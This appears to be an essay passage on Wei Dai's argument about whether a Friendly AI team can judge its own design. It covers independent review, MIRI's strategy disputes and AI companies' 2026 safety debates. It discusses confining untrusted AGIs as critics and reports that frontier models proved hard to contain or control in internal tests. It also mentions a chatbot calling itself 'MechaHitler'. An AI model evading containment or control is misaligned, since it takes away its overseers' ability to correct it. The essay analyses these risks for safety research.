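Suppose one reader finds 30 errors and another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reader caught 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all errors, her 24 must be 60% of the total:

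Estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the readers have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 of the estimated 40 errors, so about four remain. The calculation assumes that an error the first reader catches is no easier for the second to catch than any other. If the text contains 20 more errors that neither reader can see, perhaps because both learned the same wrong spelling, their lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 60 and 24 errors remain.

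The commenter added that two identical lists would be strong evidence that no errors are left, depending on how many one expected beforehand. For two identical lists of 30 errors, the formula gives an estimated total of 30. But two people with exactly the same blind spots would also produce identical lists. This would be a serious worry for FAI teams that had learned the subject from the same few writers, and perfect agreement might be a reason to bring in an outsider.

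Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence directly. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A commenter answered the proofreading example with the abstract of Les Hatton's *Are N Average Software Versions Better than 1 Good Version?* (1997), which accepts this result but concludes that several versions are significantly better than one. Hatton mentions that Boeing had chosen a single very good version for its 777, while Airbus used several, at least in part.

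Some invented figures show how both results can be true. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a million. If all three share a fault that affects one input in 10,000, the vote fails on about one in 10,000. That is still ten times better than a single program, but more than 30 times worse than if the errors were independent. The shuttle's designers allowed for the same problem. Four of its computers ran identical software and voted on every decision, which protects against a broken machine but not a mistake in the program. A fifth computer with different software stood by in case the other four failed.

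Voting is harder to apply to a feasibility study, because the teams have to follow the result. Suppose five teams each have a 3% chance of wrongly approving a bad design, again independently. If any team may go ahead on its own, the chance that at least one wrongly approves the design is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which is worse than the 3% for a single team. Requiring all five to agree makes a wrong approval extremely unlikely, but it also blocks many good designs. If each team recognises a good design 90% of the time, all five will approve it only 59% of the time. The rule also has to bind a team that is sure the others are wrong, which is the breakaway problem again.

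One commenter proposed giving the teams different pieces with some overlap, so that errors would show up in the overlap. This takes less work than repeating everything, but it doesn't catch an error that every team shares.

### Rival designs that everyone attacks

Dai's model was open cryptography, where dozens of teams submit competing designs for a standard algorithm and then attack one another's, along with the rest of the research community. The teams try in earnest to find flaws because each wants its rivals' designs to lose, and the attackers are much less likely to share a blind spot than two halves of a small team. Dai thought this approach would suit Friendly AI if the organisation building it had enough people and money, which he considered unlikely.

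A recent case shows that this can work well but slowly. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so going from 128 bits to 64 would divide an attacker's work by 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

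Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage, and HAWK's designers did what Dai wanted an FAI team to be able to do. But people who were trying to break the design missed its flaw for two years, until a new kind of attacker came along, and they could not have known from those two years how much longer to wait. An FAI team in the same position might have switched its design on.

Open review also means publishing the design. Publishing HAWK gave away nothing dangerous, but an FAI design would probably teach readers a good deal about building AGI. A team that keeps its work secret can't have the whole world attack it, and in cryptography people trust an algorithm because it has survived public attacks.

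### Confined AIs as critics

Muehlhauser mentioned another idea in the thread, which he credited to Carl Shulman. Confined AGIs or uploads would work on small pieces of the FAI problem and criticise each other's results. Confinement limits what an untrustworthy critic can do, and small pieces are easier for humans to check. The plan would also supply the many reviewers that Dai thought an FAI organisation probably couldn't afford. It requires AIs or uploads that are capable enough to help but not yet dangerous, and their criticism must be useful.

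HAWK suggests that AI criticism can already be excellent when people can check the result. Judging the quality of safety research is a different skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, 60% is slightly less than two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so progress elsewhere had not carried over to this task.

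More critics would help if they made different mistakes. A majority vote of 13 independent critics, each right 60% of the time, would be right 77% of the time, the same as the human estimate. But 13 copies of one model are far from independent, and models from different companies may have learned from much the same text. TASTE measures agreement with today's experts, so a model could score perfectly and still share their blind spots.

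### Whether a careful team can finish first

All these safeguards take money and time, and commenters disagreed about whether a careful team would have enough of either. When Dai wrote that an FAI organisation probably wouldn't have the resources for his cryptographic model, a commenter asked why not, arguing that if caution was the correct position, people would come to see that and provide the money. Another participant replied that funding tends to grow slowly, so a team with few safeguards could start sooner because it needs less money. That team would also work faster because it has fewer constraints to meet.

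The first commenter thought this would not matter if AGI was several decades away, because by then everyone would accept the need for caution and only unfunded "stupid cranks" would work without safeguards. The other participant answered with an example that used deliberately arbitrary dates. Researchers finish proving the theory of FAI in 2050, and everybody accepts it by 2070. In 2090 several governments can afford to build an AGI without Friendliness, which is much cheaper, but they cannot afford a Friendly one until 2120. The governments would then have to wait 30 years, each fearing that another might not, and the first to finish could control the whole future. The participant thought somebody would very likely give in to the temptation to build an AGI without Friendliness.

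The reply was that anyone who gave in to this temptation would die along with everyone else. If the danger had been proved, anyone clever enough to build an AGI would understand the proof and hold back.

This depends on a proof that nobody is likely to have. Proving that one design is Friendly does not prove the much stronger claim that every other design is disastrous. A third commenter gave the counterexample of an AI that is Friendly except that it will destroy humanity if it ever becomes almost perfectly certain that time-travelling aliens carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. This AI fails any strict definition of Friendliness, but it would probably behave exactly like a Friendly AI forever. A government that wanted to go ahead in 2090 could hope that its cheaper design was another harmless exception.

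The participant who had proposed the example also pointed out that an AGI might be Friendly to its builders at everyone else's expense. Even a perfect understanding of the theory would not stop a race to build such an AGI, because the builders would expect to benefit. Whoever got funding a week before the others would win, and a team in that much of a hurry is more likely to cut corners and make a mistake.

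The objection is strongest against safeguards that slow down construction, such as testing every part twice. Suppose these raise a team's chance of getting the goals right from 20% to 40%, but cut its chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%. Its chance of building the first superintelligence and getting it right then falls from 10% to 8%. The objection doesn't apply to a review that ends in a decision to stop, because a team that should not build anything loses nothing by being late.

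## The dispute over MIRI's strategy and whether research can be stopped

Luke Muehlhauser joined the discussion of Dai's post in September 2013, sixteen months after it appeared. He wrote that he had nothing special to say about how to keep a team sane, but he found several of the commenters' safeguards reasonable and hoped the answer would become clearer as the situation developed. MIRI was still years from having an FAI team, and he was less confident than Yudkowsky that it should ever try to build an FAI itself. He asked Dai whether the question mattered for policy yet.

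Dai argued that every safeguard anyone had proposed would at least double the resources Friendly AI (FAI) needed, putting careful builders further behind people who ignored Friendliness. FAI also had its own technical problems, and the history of philosophy suggested that nobody could become confident in many new philosophical ideas quickly. He concluded that working on FAI now did little good compared with the harm of bringing AGI closer, which leaves less time for any other plan to work. His conclusion applied to MIRI, which in 2013 was running workshops to interest talented young people in FAI theory.

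### Mathematics or strategy

Muehlhauser answered that he had always expected FAI to be extremely hard. He gave a nonprofit only a slim chance of building one before anyone else built AGI, or even of noticeably speeding up AGI, so he thought MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. This reply weakens both halves of Dai's argument, since an organisation too small to build FAI first may also be too small to speed up AGI. It doesn't account for the people outside MIRI whom the workshops might inspire, a point Dai soon raised.

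Dai wanted MIRI to recruit people to work on strategy, or which route humanity should take to a good Singularity. He saw no downside to this, but thought that someone recruited for FAI theory might get absorbed in a technical problem and keep working on it even after the work turned out to help AGI in general. He accused MIRI of making almost no effort to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy, that he had been interviewing experts on it for MIRI's blog, and that MIRI had paid Carl Shulman for years to work mostly on it.

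He chose mathematics partly because he expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to solve the technical problems. He wanted to know how hard FAI was mathematically and philosophically, what kinds of researchers it needed, which parts outsiders could do, and which parts were dangerous enough to keep secret. He compared this to molecular nanotechnology, where people who worked through the physics found that "grey goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything) is probably easier to avoid than some of the other dangers, although it seems the worst from a distance.

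Dai asked what MIRI had learned so far. "Very little", Muehlhauser replied, because it had only just started. Dai thought this approach risked a lot of harm to gain information. A month later, Muehlhauser gave Holden Karnofsky other reasons for MIRI's strategy, in a discussion Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said that technical problems attracted very able people more easily than strategy did, and got more attention from academics. Once these people had arrived, he could interest them in strategy too, and he was starting a reading group with some of the workshop participants on the draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

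These are sensible reasons for an organisation that wants to grow. Dai replied that they would justify the choice only if academic interest in FAI mathematics did as much good as academic interest in strategy, and he wasn't sure that interest in the mathematics did any good.

### 120 points of safety against 40

Muehlhauser also made an argument that did not depend on MIRI winning. Even if FAI is extremely hard, he asked, wouldn't Dai prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40? Most people would instinctively say yes, because in ordinary engineering a partly successful safety effort is better than none.

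Dai said it was not clear. An almost-Friendly AI, whose goals are close to good ones but wrong in some way that matters, could be worse than an AI that is indifferent to people. The standard example of an indifferent AI is one that turns everything into paperclips. It kills everyone, but it has no reason to create suffering. An AI built to care about human experience has to represent minds and what is good or bad for them, and a small mistake in such a design could produce an AI that keeps minds in existence and makes them suffer. In the space of possible designs, the terrible goals are close to the good ones, so a project aiming at the good ones is more likely to hit them than a project that never thought about human welfare. (Dai also mentioned acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between agents that can predict each other but never communicate. He thought a philosophically sophisticated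 UFAI might compete with FAIs there. Muehlhauser had not studied the subject and declined to comment.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 points of effort give a 2% chance of a good outcome and a 1% chance of a terrible one, and that 120 points give 10% and 4%. All other outcomes have zero value. The extra effort raises the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points and the chance of a terrible one by 3, so it is worthwhile unless the terrible outcome is more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as bad as the good one is good. People who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness could easily put the ratio higher.

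The possibility also undermines the most pessimistic case for going ahead, so even people who think humanity will probably lose anyway need a sane team. Nesov estimates that the world has only a 3% chance without early FAI research. With that estimate, wrongly launching a design lost almost nothing in the earlier model (H was about 3), and even a team that always said "go" was worth about 5. If one in ten of the wrongly launched designs were as bad as success is good, H would be about 13, and the same team would be worth about −4.

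Muehlhauser agreed with Dai about almost-Friendly AI, and said an earlier discussion had already persuaded him. He wanted to know how much an attempt at FAI raises the chance of such an AI, and how much of an increase people should accept. He thought FAI research could answer this question, too, better than any other kind of research. In October he gave Karnofsky the same example, asking how many worse-than-paperclipping AIs surround the Friendly ones and how much more work it takes to get past them. The question is important, but a team that investigates it by developing designs gets closer to the almost-Friendly designs it is worried about.

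Dai suggested a different kind of safety research, which would assume from the start that people may have to deploy a not-quite-Friendly AI to prevent something worse. Muehlhauser said that Shulman had spent a lot of time on this, and that he himself was happy for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, to work on it too.

### A mission that can't change and a crowd that can't be recalled

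By this point Muehlhauser suspected that Dai was less worried about MIRI's mathematics than about "mission lock-in", in which an organisation stays on its course out of habit and a wish to have been right. Muehlhauser did not think even Yudkowsky was confident enough to seriously attempt an FAI despite mounting evidence that the result might be terrible.

Dai had less confidence in Yudkowsky's rationality than Muehlhauser did, but he said he worried more about the other people MIRI was drawing into problems it considered safe to work on in public. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which problems are safe, and FAI problems are closely tied to AGI problems. The newcomers would publish interesting papers that attracted more people, some of whom would care only about the technical puzzles. If MIRI then decided that nobody should attempt FAI, or noticed that it had caused a lot of unwanted AGI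 research, Dai asked, "How do you get everyone to stop?"

The outsiders, unlike the breakaway team, were never part of the group that decided to stop. They never agreed to follow MIRI's decisions and may never have heard of them. If MIRI had interested 200 people and 90% of them stopped on request, the remaining 20 would still be twice as many as in a ten-person FAI team. Making MIRI's own staff more rational would help only by making them better able to foresee this problem.

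The problem is also worse if AI develops gradually in many places, because one team's decision to stop would then have little effect. Dai had told Muehlhauser that he was about evenly divided between Yudkowsky's expectation that one AI would improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind, and the economist Robin Hanson's expectation that progress would be slower and widely distributed.

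Muehlhauser wrote that he now understood the concern. Dai was about to visit, and Yudkowsky had suggested that the three of them talk in person. Dai looked forward to it but warned that Yudkowsky was much better at arguing in real time than he was, and asked them to remember this if the conversation was one-sided. A reader asked for a summary afterwards, but the thread doesn't contain one.

### Strategy that nobody had written down

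That private conversation illustrated another of Dai's complaints. Muehlhauser had told him that new strategic insights were hard to find, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others had found most of the easy ones over the previous 15 years. But Dai found strategic ideas fairly easy to write up, and his posts were well received. Muehlhauser had the impression that the insiders had already considered most of those ideas. At MIRI's strategy meetings, people quickly got to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down.

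Dai asked whether he was alone in finding it crazy that humanity would reach the Singularity after only two or three people had thought hard about how to get a good outcome, unless others did their own work on strategy. Muehlhauser, who had tried many ways to get the ideas written up since he arrived in 2011, said Dai was "preaching to the choir". He said more pay would not make Yudkowsky or Shulman write faster, and hiring people to interview them had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing himself. They also had other valuable work, such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which was the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

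Dai replied that the arguments were not much use even to MIRI, because outsiders could not check them. This bears on the question of sanity because a team can be overconfident about its strategy as easily as about its design, and outsiders cannot find flaws in arguments they have not seen. He also thought MIRI was putting people off by telling them they had to catch up with unpublished knowledge, when they only needed to catch up with what was public.

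In 2011 he had told Shulman he was seriously concerned that the institute, given enough money and talent, would start an FAI project without properly weighing the costs and benefits, or without reconsidering as it learned more. He wanted it to publish the reasons for every major strategic decision, perhaps by releasing the minutes of its board meetings. Shulman thought the concern reasonable but worried that published minutes would stop people from speaking frankly about possible partners and employees. A commenter expected the real decisions to move into informal conversations before the meetings, so the minutes would not show how they were made.

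Muehlhauser also opposed publishing the minutes. They left out most of the arguments, which people had made in dozens of conversations outside the board. He expected to learn more from an hour each with Paul Christiano and Bostrom than from spending four hours writing up a strategy for strangers to comment on. He also worried that readers without enough background would think he sounded crazy. Anna Salamon, who also worked at the institute, recalled saying that public discussion would take too long, but admitted that this had been a rationalisation. She had actually wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcome she couldn't predict.

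In the 2013 exchange, Muehlhauser suggested that people could write up strategy faster if they lowered their standards, and offered to try it himself. He posted *Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI*, a quick sketch of his views on the main alternative to building FAI directly. He doubted that FAI needed people with IQs above 200. He thought researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably work it out in 50 to 150 years if they were solving the right problems and did not have to race against UFAI. If they failed, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140. Amplification would also speed up economic growth, and he leaned towards thinking slower growth was better for FAI.

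One commenter came close to Dai's original question, arguing that whether people with IQs of 150 can build an FAI matters less than how often they are right when they think they have built one, and whether more intelligent people would be right more often. But much of the discussion was about other things, including a quarrel over whether a study Muehlhauser had linked supported his aside about IQ and atheism. Muehlhauser reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, though another participant had found the post useful. In 2025 Dai came across the post while looking for something else. He had apparently forgotten it, although its acknowledgements thank him for feedback.

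The lack of a written record later made it hard to settle what MIRI had planned. When Dai described MIRI's old plan in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* as building an AI "to take over the world", Oliver Habryka said he had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers and did not think this had been their plan. A former participant in MIRI's discussions remembered talk of drastic actions such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Dai changed his wording to "world-altering" and remarked that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish what had been common knowledge twelve years earlier.

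### MIRI's change of course

Yudkowsky described MIRI's plan in the October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic) and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He said that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with Friendliness, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". In his view, the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but the project doing it had to take safety far more seriously than any existing one, and to have done so from the beginning. He had little hope of approaching another AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe.

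Steinhardt was less convinced that builders had to design safety in from the start, and asked what kind of guarantee Yudkowsky would accept. Yudkowsky said that a team able to reach a well-founded 90% chance of success could almost certainly reach 99.99999% with a little more effort, and should. This supports Muehlhauser's belief that Yudkowsky would not launch a design he thought doubtful, but it is less reassuring about a design he was wrongly sure of, because the team would calculate the percentage itself.

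Early in 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had also agreed on new bylaws under which MIRI would build a superintelligence only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary. An AI-written timeline in the discussion of *Relitigating* quotes MIRI's own documents on its later changes of strategy. Around 2015 (people who were there disagree about the date), MIRI's aim shifted from an FAI that would look after the whole future to a limited AI that would do one job, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. In December 2020, it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, and that it wanted governments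 to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI (2025), in an appeal for donations, likewise says that its focus was technical from 2000 to about 2022 and that it now concentrates on raising the alarm. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book as part of this campaign. One page of its website, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, argues that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence or how careful they say they are, because nobody understands AI well enough to control the result. This position is a long way from "just go do it", and it is hard to argue that MIRI was locked into its mission.

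It took ten years, though. Dai thought Yudkowsky's ability to change his mind at all put him in at least the top 1% of humanity, but that sometimes taking years to do so was very damaging. The 2018 policy was the closest MIRI came to addressing Dai's worry about outsiders, since people can't build on results they never see. It also made MIRI's work harder for outsiders to check, which had been his other complaint.

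### Whether safety advocates helped to start AGI companies

When MIRI called for a halt, it most needed to persuade people at companies that its own circle may have helped to start. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai could not find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction.

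A commenter on *Relitigating* thought this history was evidence against publicity, not against the plan to build FAI, because Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people without MIRI trying to build anything. The commenter doubted that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had been trying to beat MIRI to superintelligence, and guessed that he expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. DeepMind's technical approach was also very different. The commenter thought that publicity about superintelligence probably did bring it closer, but also helped create the field that works on making it safe.

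This is awkward for Dai. In 2004 he had himself urged the institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI", and in 2013 he saw no downside to interesting people in strategy. If the commenter is right, he correctly predicted that MIRI would attract people it could not recall, but underestimated how much of the attraction would come from the warnings he recommended. Legg did not need a theorem from MIRI to be inspired. (The warnings may still have been worth giving, and in 2000 Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous.)

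People disagree even more about funding. A commenter on *What Just Happened* thought MIRI's technical work had not made the situation significantly worse but that, according to writers the commenter admired, Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had. Another commenter, on *What Did AI Safety's Specific Funding of AGI R&D Labs Lead To?*, called the OpenAI grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. Settling this would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

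Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who also donates to AI safety. He argued that Anthropic would otherwise have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, and that it was not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. Dai declined an opportunity to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. He also wanted to avoid biasing his thoughts and statements in Anthropic's favour. A shareholder judging whether a company should stop is in much the same position as an FAI researcher judging FAI.

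### Companies facing the decision in 2026

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai extended his 2013 argument to safety research in general. He wrote that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem with it, so solving the visible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. This argument depends on leaders holding back when they see a problem, which one commenter doubted they do. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter thought that the fear of advancing AI by accident had prevented more progress on safety than on AI.

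The AI companies are now testing that assumption. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back.

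Dai had feared that people whose standing depended on a project would be unable to see that it should stop. Many of these employees evidently can see it, or at least suspect it, even though their careers and often their shares are at stake. But they can't make the decision themselves and can only try to persuade management, or leave. Dai's feasibility team, by contrast, was supposed to judge its own work and act on the verdict.

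Withholding a model is also a much weaker step than abandoning it. As Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company can still use it to write code and do research, including on its successor, so the public may see a pause while development continues.

A company that stopped its own AI development completely could not make its competitors stop. For that reason, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies turned to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools, which did not yet exist, to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dai had raised the same problem with Muehlhauser in 2013.
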